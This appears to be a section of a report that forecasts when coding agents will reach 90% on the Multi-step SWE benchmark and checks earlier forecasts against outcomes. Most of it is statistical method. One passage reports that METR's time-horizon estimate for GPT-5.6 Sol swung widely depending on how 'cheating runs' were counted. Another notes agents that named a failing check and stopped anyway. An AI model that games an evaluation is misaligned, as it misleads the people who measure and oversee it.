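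A better approach is to estimate what share of steps a model would pass if it solved 90% of its attempts. The borrowed rates suit steps better than whole tasks, because a step resembles a single task in the other coding sets. Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of all steps and solved 18.5% of its attempts, so it passed about 47% of the steps in its failed attempts. If failed attempts still pass about 47% of their steps, a model with a 90% solve rate would pass 94.7% of all steps (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.47), which is 2.6 units of log-odds above Opus 5.5's share. If future failures are instead isolated mistakes, the model would have to pass about 98.7% of steps, which is 4.1 units above.

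The third estimate treats the 38 unsolved tasks separately. Opus 5.5 succeeded in 41% of its attempts at the other 31, but even if it solved those every time, it would score only 45%. Four failures on a single unsolved task are compatible with a true solve rate as high as 53%. But Opus 5.5 failed all 152 attempts at the 38 tasks, so its average solve rate on them must be low. If that rate were 1%, it would fail all 152 about 22% of the time. If the 38 tasks start at 1% and the other 31 at 41%, and both groups improve at the same pace, the average solve rate across all 69 tasks reaches 90% after 6.1 units.

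Counting from the release of Opus 5.5, these distances and rates give the following dates for a 90% solve rate:

| Borrowed rate | From steps passed (2.6 units) | From the solve rate (3.7 units) | With unsolved tasks separate (6.1 units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4 | April 2027 | July 2027 | February 2028 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | November 2028 | September 2029 | September 2031 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | December 2030 | September 2032 | September 2036 |
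| DeepSWE 1.1 | 2033 | 2036 | 2042 |

The rate of progress affects the forecast much more than the method does. For a given rate, the longest wait is 2.3 times the shortest. For a given method, the wait is almost 12 times as long at the slowest rate as at the fastest.

The third column of dates seems the most realistic because it accounts for how unevenly the agents succeed. But it depends heavily on the assumed 1% success rate on the unsolved tasks. If the true success rate is 0.1%, the date is another six months later at the fastest rate and 22 months later at the FrontierCode rate.

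### What if some tasks are flawed?

All these dates assume that agents can solve every task. Seven impossible tasks, fewer than one in five of those still unsolved, would limit the score to 62 out of 69, or 89.9%, which is below the target. If four tasks are impossible, agents can still reach the target, but the date estimated from the solve rate is two months later at the fastest rate and eight months later at the FrontierCode rate.

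Chains of steps are especially vulnerable to bad grading. If graders wrongly rejected 1.3% of correct steps at random, an agent that made no mistakes would pass slightly less than 90% of its attempts. Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, audited the graders of SWE-Bench Pro and found a false negative rate of 25%. At that rate, a perfect agent would pass about 12% of attempts at Multi-step SWE. Opus 5.5 already does better, so the graders for Multi-step SWE must be more accurate.

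Zeng and colleagues took unusual care. Experienced engineers reviewed every task twice, and every step has a reference solution, so probably few steps are impossible. A grader might still reject valid work that differs from the reference. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that some of these faults may remain.

A forecaster can turn this into a probability by assuming a share of flawed tasks. Epoch AI estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which engineers had also screened, were flawed. If each task in Multi-step SWE has a 5% chance of being impossible, the chance that seven or more are impossible is 6%. If each has a 10% chance, that probability rises to 54%. The illustrative forecast uses 25%, slightly below the midpoint of 6% and 54%, because some flaws would not stop a good agent. The 25% is a judgment, and it could change considerably if an expert inspected the unsolved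 tasks.

### From dates to probabilities

To get a probability distribution, the forecaster draws a value for each uncertain quantity, calculates the date when the target would be reached, and repeats this thousands of times. The share of dates before the end of 2027, for example, is the probability of reaching the target by then.

The starting score is one such quantity. Zeng and colleagues resampled the 69 tasks with replacement and got a 95% interval of 11.6% to 25.7% for Opus 5.5. That interval describes how the model might do on a different set of similar tasks. This forecast is about these particular tasks, so resampling the attempts within each task makes more sense, and it gives a margin of roughly three percentage points either way. At a rate of 0.2 a month, the two ends of that range are about two months apart, which is small enough to leave out of the calculation below.

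The rate of progress needs a much wider distribution. Four task sets and one pair of models are too few to estimate it by resampling, so the illustrative forecast uses a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale). Its median is 0.2 a month, between the rates for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench 4, and its 80% interval runs from 0.07 to 0.6. This leaves a small chance of progress as fast as on FrontierMath and some chance of progress as slow as on the other two coding sets. The forecast gives each of the three distances a weight of one third.

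With these inputs, it is possible to calculate the probabilities directly:

| Agents reach 90% | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|
| by the end of June 2027 | 16% |
| by the end of 2027 | 30% |
| by the end of 2028 | 48% |
| by the end of 2030 | 64% |
| ever | 75% |

The median date is early 2029, or May 2028 if enough of the tasks are sound. There is a 10% chance of success by April 2027. The fastest rate alone would make success by then quite likely, while DeepSWE alone would almost rule it out.

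This calculation keeps the rate of progress constant within each draw. Progress might instead speed up, perhaps because agents help with AI research, or slow down as the easy gains run out. Suppose the first unit of log-odds takes five months and each further unit takes 10% less time than the last. The wait for 3.7 units then falls from 18 months to 16, and the wait for 6.1 units falls from 31 months to 24. If each further unit takes 10% more time than the last, the waits rise to 21 and 40 months. A full simulation should include both possibilities, which would widen the distribution mainly at later dates.

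### How the AI Futures Project simulates dates

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, used the same general approach for a much larger question. Lifland and Jurkovic simulated when AI could replace an AI company's best programmers and work far faster and more cheaply than they do. Each run of their time-horizon model starts from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and draws a required horizon, a doubling time and a shape for the growth.

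Lifland's required horizon had a median of ten years of human work and an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. The doubling time had a median of 4.5 months and an interval from 2.5 to 9 months. Lifland put 45% probability on a constant doubling time, 45% on each doubling taking 10% less time than the last, and 10% on each taking 10% more. Lifland also drew values for the time needed to make the AI cheap and fast enough, and for how far companies' internal models are ahead of public ones.

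With the median values, the forecast depends heavily on the shape of the trend. Going from a horizon of 15 minutes to one of ten working years takes about 16 doublings. That is six years if the doubling time stays constant, three if doublings get shorter and 14 if they get longer. In the accelerating case, the intervals shrink so quickly that even an unlimited number of doublings would take only 45 months, so even large uncertainty about the required horizon hardly affects the date. The shape matters less on Multi-step SWE because the target is only a few units of log-odds away.

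The first version of this model gave Lifland a median of 2027, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. Changes a month later moved the median to 2029 and the interval to 2026 to 2052. The forecasters later found a programming error in how they had modelled AI speeding up its own development, which had moved a median by about nine months. Even a detailed distribution from a simulation depends on a few judgments and on correct code.

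In their RE-Bench model, Lifland and Jurkovic draw the times needed to overcome the remaining obstacles with a positive correlation, because if one obstacle is hard, the others probably are too. With independent draws, long and short times would partly cancel out, making the total look too certain. The same reasoning applies to Multi-step SWE. If version upgrades need several more generations of models, long feature tasks may well need them too.

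### What more testing could settle

In the illustrative forecast, the rate of progress accounts for about 86% of the variance in the logarithm of the waiting time, and the choice of distance for the rest. More attempts with Opus 5.5 would reduce the uncertainty in its solve rate but barely change the forecast date.

Attempts with older models would help much more. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are missing from the results, and testing them would extend the trend from three weeks to five months without waiting for a new release. The gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra would be 0.15 a month if GPT-5.6 Sol solved 5% of its attempts, and 0.57 a month if it solved 2%. Scores this low would need more than four attempts per task to tell those two cases apart well.

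More attempts on the unsolved tasks could also show which ones are possible. But finding rare successes could take 100 attempts or more per task, and the three successful attempts at the Ethereum task each took 6.4 to 7.5 hours, so doing this for all 38 tasks would be very expensive. Having experts inspect those tasks first would be cheaper. Zeng and colleagues also plan to start agents on later steps from the reference solution, which would show whether agents fail a step because it is hard in itself or because of their own earlier code.

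Scaffolds are another source of uncertainty that testing can reduce. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that OpenAI models scored 4 to 25 points higher in Codex CLI than in a basic command-line scaffold. Gemini 4 Argon ran in a fairly simple scaffold on Multi-step SWE, so its 10.1% may underestimate what the model can do.

A scaffold that made agents keep working might also help. Only 12% of failed steps ended within five minutes of the time limit. In 26% of all failed steps, the agent named a failing check or a missing feature and stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. Opus 5.5 reported such gaps in 68% of its failed steps. If a scaffold sent it back to work and it fixed half of those, it would pass about 71% of steps instead of 57%, which equals about three months of progress at a rate of 0.2. Zeng and colleagues did not test such a scaffold,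 and the agents may have stopped because they did not know how to continue.

None of these tests can show whether the next models will improve as fast as the last ones did, or whether they will start to solve version upgrades. The first result from a new flagship model on the set will provide better evidence. If the model succeeds in 35% of its attempts, including some at tasks that all nine earlier models failed, the slow rates will look much less likely. If it scores 35% only because it is more reliable on the 31 tasks that agents have already solved, the later dates in the last column will look more likely.

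## How past forecasts turned out

The illustrative forecast for Multi-step SWE will take years to check, but several older forecasts about agents can already be checked. In March 2025, Apollo Research extended the trend in models' ratings to predict agents' scores in January 2026. The AI Digest asked 421 people to predict scores at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI helped analyse the answers. The AI 2027 scenario included a predicted score for the summer of 2025. Around the turn of the year, Cotra and some of METR's staff predicted how long agents' time horizons would be at the end of 2026.

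### Forecasts beside outcomes

The table gives Apollo Research's forecasts for the best available scaffold, except on RE-Bench, where Apollo had data only for unoptimised agents. Cybench is a set of problems from professional hacking competitions.

| Forecaster | Measure and date | Forecast | Outcome | Agents compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | SWE-bench Verified, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% | 3 months behind |
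| Apollo Research | Cybench, January 2026 | 66% | 82% | 6 months ahead |
| Apollo Research | RE-Bench, January 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | 17 months ahead |
| AI Digest survey, median | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | 6 months behind |
| AI Digest survey, median | Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | 11 months ahead |
| AI Digest survey, median | RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1 month ahead |
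| AI Digest survey, median | OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | 4 to 5 months ahead |
| AI Digest survey, median | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | less than 1 month ahead |
| AI 2027 | SWE-bench Verified, end of August 2025 | 85% | about 75% | at least 4 months behind |
| Cotra | 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | 24 hours | about 40 hours by November | 8 months ahead |
| METR staff | 50% time horizon over 16 hours, end of 2026 | 68% likely | apparently yes | – |
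| METR staff | 50% time horizon over 32 hours, end of 2026 | 29% likely | apparently yes | – |

The last column gives each miss as a length of time. For example, Apollo Research expected 66% on Cybench in January 2026 and 90% around December, a rise of about 0.14 in log-odds a month. At that pace, agents would have reached 82% in July, so they were about six months ahead. The survey asked about only one date, so its expected pace is calculated from the best score when the survey began and the median forecast.

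The survey missed by 7 points on SWE-bench Verified and by almost 13 on OSWorld. Measured in months, however, the SWE-bench Verified miss was larger, because scores rise slowly near the top of the curve.

### Why the forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high

Survey respondents expected a high score because reasoning models are good at programming, laboratories optimise for SWE-bench Verified, and scores often climb quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. Epoch AI agrees with these arguments and finds it slightly puzzling that the score was not closer to 90%. It doubts that flawed tasks were responsible, because they make up only 5 to 10% of the set.

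However, a ceiling slows progress well before the score reaches it. Apollo Research's curve for SWE-bench Verified levels off at 100%. Scaling it down to level off at 90 to 95% lowers the forecast from 87% to between 78 and 83%, a range that includes the actual score. This correction is rough, because refitting the curve with a lower ceiling would also make it steeper. Even so, flawed tasks could explain much of the miss. The survey's median was also above 87%, the share of tasks that at least one model had solved in Epoch AI's runs.

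The survey first gave a best score of 55% as the starting point, then changed it to 71.7% while people were still answering, after OpenAI announced its o3 model. Some respondents still reasoned from the lower number, which should have made their forecasts lower, but the median forecast was still too high. Agents finished about four months behind the forecast if the starting point is 55%, and about six months behind if it is 71.7%.

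### Why the forecasts for Cybench and RE-Bench were too low

A few dozen respondents explained their forecasts for Cybench. Some thought the tasks were hard and did not extrapolate from the earlier scores. Others expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. This second group overestimated the laboratories' reluctance.

Apollo Research extrapolated Cybench scores but missed by 16 points. One likely reason is that testers had put little effort into the benchmark. Apollo Research's forecasts for basic and optimised scaffolds were only 11 points apart on Cybench, compared with 33 on SWE-bench Verified. When testers later try harder, scores can rise faster than the old trend. Most of Apollo Research's data also predated reasoning models.

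Elicitation probably explains part of the miss on RE-Bench too. METR had not put much effort into improving the performance of the models it scored, so Apollo Research was forecasting the results of a fairly basic agent, whereas the outcome of 1.13 is the best score the survey's organisers could find.

That score, from Google's Gemini 3 Pro, also covers only five of the seven RE-Bench tasks. Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have scored higher. If Gemini 3 Pro had scored 0.6 on each of the two missing tasks, its average would have been 0.98, just below the expert level of 1. But Apollo Research's forecast of 0.73 was too low in any case, because the average would have fallen that far only if the model had made the starting code worse on at least one of the missing tasks.

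### Did the predicted dates hold?

Apollo Research also predicted when agents would reach a high score on each set.

| Target | Central date | 95% interval | Best score at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | 80.9% |
| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 82% |
| 1 on RE-Bench | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | 1.13 |

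Judging by the five RE-Bench tasks with results, agents reached the expert level by the end of 2025, about a year before the forecast's central date. That is inside the forecast interval, but the interval spans almost eight years, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

For the two 90% targets, the scores at the end of 2025 show only whether agents were on course. If scores had kept rising from there at the pace Apollo Research expected, agents would have reached both targets around June 2026. That is three months later than forecast for SWE-bench Verified and six months earlier for Cybench, but within both forecast intervals. However, Cybench scores rose faster than expected during 2025, and at that pace they would have reached 90% in late April 2026, very close to the start of the interval. The interval was supposed to leave only a 2.5% chance of an earlier date,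 so it was probably too narrow on the early side.

The errors were also larger than the backtest suggested. The method Apollo Research chose had a typical error of 9.5 points in the backtest, often over periods of only a few months. Its typical error was 12 points when forecasting SWE-bench Verified and Cybench about ten months ahead.

### How good was the survey?

The AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. Almost three quarters said they had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were therefore much more likely than the public to expect fast progress, and their accuracy is weak evidence of how well other groups would have done.

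Respondents who expected transformative AI by 2030 predicted scores on the five task sets slightly less accurately than those who expected it later, but the difference was small enough to be chance (p = 0.39).

The combined median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the outcome partly by luck, because early and late forecasts erred in opposite directions. Before OpenAI announced o3, which scored about 24% in OpenAI's own tests, the median was around 30% below the eventual result. Afterwards it was around 10% too high. The starting score and the outcome also came from different evaluators. When Epoch AI ran its own tests, o3's highest score was 18.7%.

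OSWorld's tasks changed during the forecast. A major update in July 2025 altered most of them, and about a tenth rely on live websites. Epoch AI first reported an outcome of 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%, which raised the forecast's error from 6 points to almost 13. Some respondents had expected slow progress because agents would need to interpret the screen, but agents could do much of the work without the graphical interface.

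Respondents could also give an 80% interval with each forecast. On each of the five task sets, between 70% and 87% of these intervals contained the outcome. The average was 81%, close to the ideal 80%. However, only about two in five respondents gave a valid interval, and the result is based on only five outcomes, however many people forecast them.

The same people did worse on questions about AI's effects in the world. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. Only 58% of their 80% intervals contained the actual figure. They also gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did.

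### AI 2027

AI 2027 forecast that AI agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025. In *tdko's Shortform* by tdo (2025), a thread on the forum LessWrong, Aaron Staley pointed out that the best score that month was 75%, up from about 64% when AI 2027 came out. The best score was still 80.9% at the end of December, so agents were at least four months late.

The scenario's time horizons were also too long at first. Another participant in the thread noted that its accelerating curve showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5, released that August, had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. METR's data for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes, or just over two hours after the adjustment for failures on very short tasks. If horizons double every four months, agents were roughly five to eight months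 behind the scenario's curve.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, ryan_greenblatt (2025) drew a similar conclusion about his own fast scenario. He had seen reasonably compelling arguments that the 50% horizon might reach eight hours by that month, but METR's figure for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes. METR's estimate passed eight hours only half a year later, at about 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

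By late 2026, the AI 2027 scenario looked too slow on at least one measure. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. Mowshowitz (2026), who summarises the assessment in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, calls this several months ahead of the scenario.

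On everyday work inside AI companies, however, AI 2027 still looks much too fast. Naam calculates that the scenario's 80% horizons are more than 100 times as long as those OpenAI and Google have published for their own staff's tasks. These results can all be true, since AI could speed up research by doing many short tasks well, but whether the scenario looks like a success or a failure depends on the measure a reader chooses.

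### The time-horizon forecasts for 2026

When Cotra made her forecast on 14 January 2026, METR's longest estimated horizon was about five hours. The trend since 2019 implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

Seven weeks later, after METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, she no longer thought it very plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She now guessed that the task length at which they fail half the time would be more than 100 hours by then, if anyone could measure it. She also pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, well-specified projects that would take people weeks or months.

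METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, estimated the best models' time horizon at about 40 hours, or a working week, which is at the top of Cotra's original range. To get from Opus 4.5's horizon to 24 hours by the end of 2026, the horizon would have had to double about every six months. At that pace, agents would have reached 40 hours in May 2027, about eight months after GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026.

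Cotra's revision may have gone too far. The November figure is 1.7 times her original median but less than half of her revised guess, so her first forecast was closer in relative terms. She based the revision partly on the estimate for Opus 4.6, which had a very wide interval whose lower end was no higher than the estimate for its predecessor. Her revised guess could still turn out to be right, since at 3.6 months per doubling, the trend from GPT-6 Astra reaches 100 hours in late January 2027, and newer models may be ahead of it.

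METR's own staff also underestimated progress. In an informal poll in late 2025, they gave an average chance of 68% that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 29% that it would exceed 32 hours. Interpolating between these gives a median of about 22 hours. Only 12 people answered the first question and 10 the second, and only about half of them were technical researchers. They put the chance that METR would have a comparable figure to report at around 60%.

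That concern was justified. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's June 2026 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 11 hours if cheating runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were excluded, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered none of these numbers robust. Cotra's original forecast would have looked too high against the first estimate, and even her revised guess would have looked low against the last.

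The 40-hour figure is uncertain. METR had changed its tasks since the forecasts, and Faisal notes that most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. If the new suite could also be off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considers possible, the true figure could be from 17 to 92 hours. That whole range is above 16 hours, but part of it is below 32, so METR's staff may have been right to doubt that the horizon would pass 32 hours.

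Forecasts that assumed a constant doubling time did no better unless they used recent data. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. At the seven-month doubling time METR published that March, agents would have reached 40 hours in early 2028, about 18 months after they apparently did. At the 143-day doubling time METR estimated for models from 2024, they would have reached 40 hours in March 2027, about seven months late. *The Customer Is the Builder*, which also used a recent trend, predicted 50% success on week-long tasks around December 2026, only three months after GPT-6 Astra's release.

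A forecast that growth would slow has not come true so far, though it has another year to run. In early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power they spent on reinforcement learning, and could not keep doing so once that share was large. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

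### Do the errors lean one way?

Most of the forecasts in the table were too low. The exceptions were all for SWE-bench Verified, where the score was already high and the ceiling is probably below 95%. In the survey, the median was too low on four of the five task sets, though only slightly on FrontierMath and RE-Bench. If each error were equally likely to go either way, at least four out of five would fall on the same side 37.5% of the time, so the survey alone is weak evidence of a bias.

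The forecasts for 2026 provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would, because Cotra and METR's staff were predicting the same quantity from almost the same data. One unexpected acceleration therefore made all their forecasts too low.

On the survey's questions about the wider world, Epoch AI found that respondents underestimated revenue but overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the figure was about 0.6%.

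Progress also sped up while many of these forecasts were running, which makes almost any forecast based on earlier data too low. Future forecasts won't necessarily be too low by the same amount, because forecasters have already responded by using faster trends. If growth slows, their forecasts will be too high. Cotra's revision may be an early example.

### Did following trends work better than judgment?

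Apollo Research and respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted three of the same scores at about the same time, so their predictions can be compared directly, though only on those three. The last column gives the error from assuming that the best score at the start of the survey, including o3's results, would not change.

| Task set | Error of Apollo Research's trend | Error of the survey's median | Error of assuming no change |
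|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 6 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| Cybench | 16 points | 20 points | 47 points |
| RE-Bench | 0.40 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The extrapolation did slightly better than the other approach on the first two sets and much worse on the third. Both approaches did far better on Cybench than a forecast of no change, but only slightly better on SWE-bench Verified.

The comparison is imperfect because many respondents also extrapolated trends and then adjusted the result. On RE-Bench, respondents with middling forecasts tended to rely on past rates of improvement, while those with high forecasts expected laboratories to optimise for tasks with such fast feedback. Some forecasts exceeded 1.82, the average of the maximum scores that RE-Bench's creators thought possible. The median forecast was still good, presumably because such extremes have little effect on it.

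Adjusting the trend by judgment improved Cotra's first forecast, raising it from under 20 hours to 24, which was closer to the outcome. In AI 2027, expecting faster growth made the forecasts for 2025 worse. An Epoch AI researcher thought a forecast as high as 75% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 was reasonable, partly because about three quarters of the problems were at graduate level or below. The crowd's forecast of 40% was much more accurate. Even forecasters with good records can miss later changes, as Cotra did by underestimating progress in 2026 after coming third out of 421 in the AI Digest survey.

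With so few cases, the sizes of the errors are more useful than the ranking of the methods. The eight forecasts from Apollo Research and the survey missed by a median of about five months, and the largest miss was 17 months. They looked ahead by a year or less, but the median date in the illustrative forecast for Multi-step SWE is more than two years away. They all predicted scores for finished work or for results on RE-Bench's continuous scale. None used the steps that agents complete in failed attempts, so methods based on those steps still have no record of forecasts made in advance.
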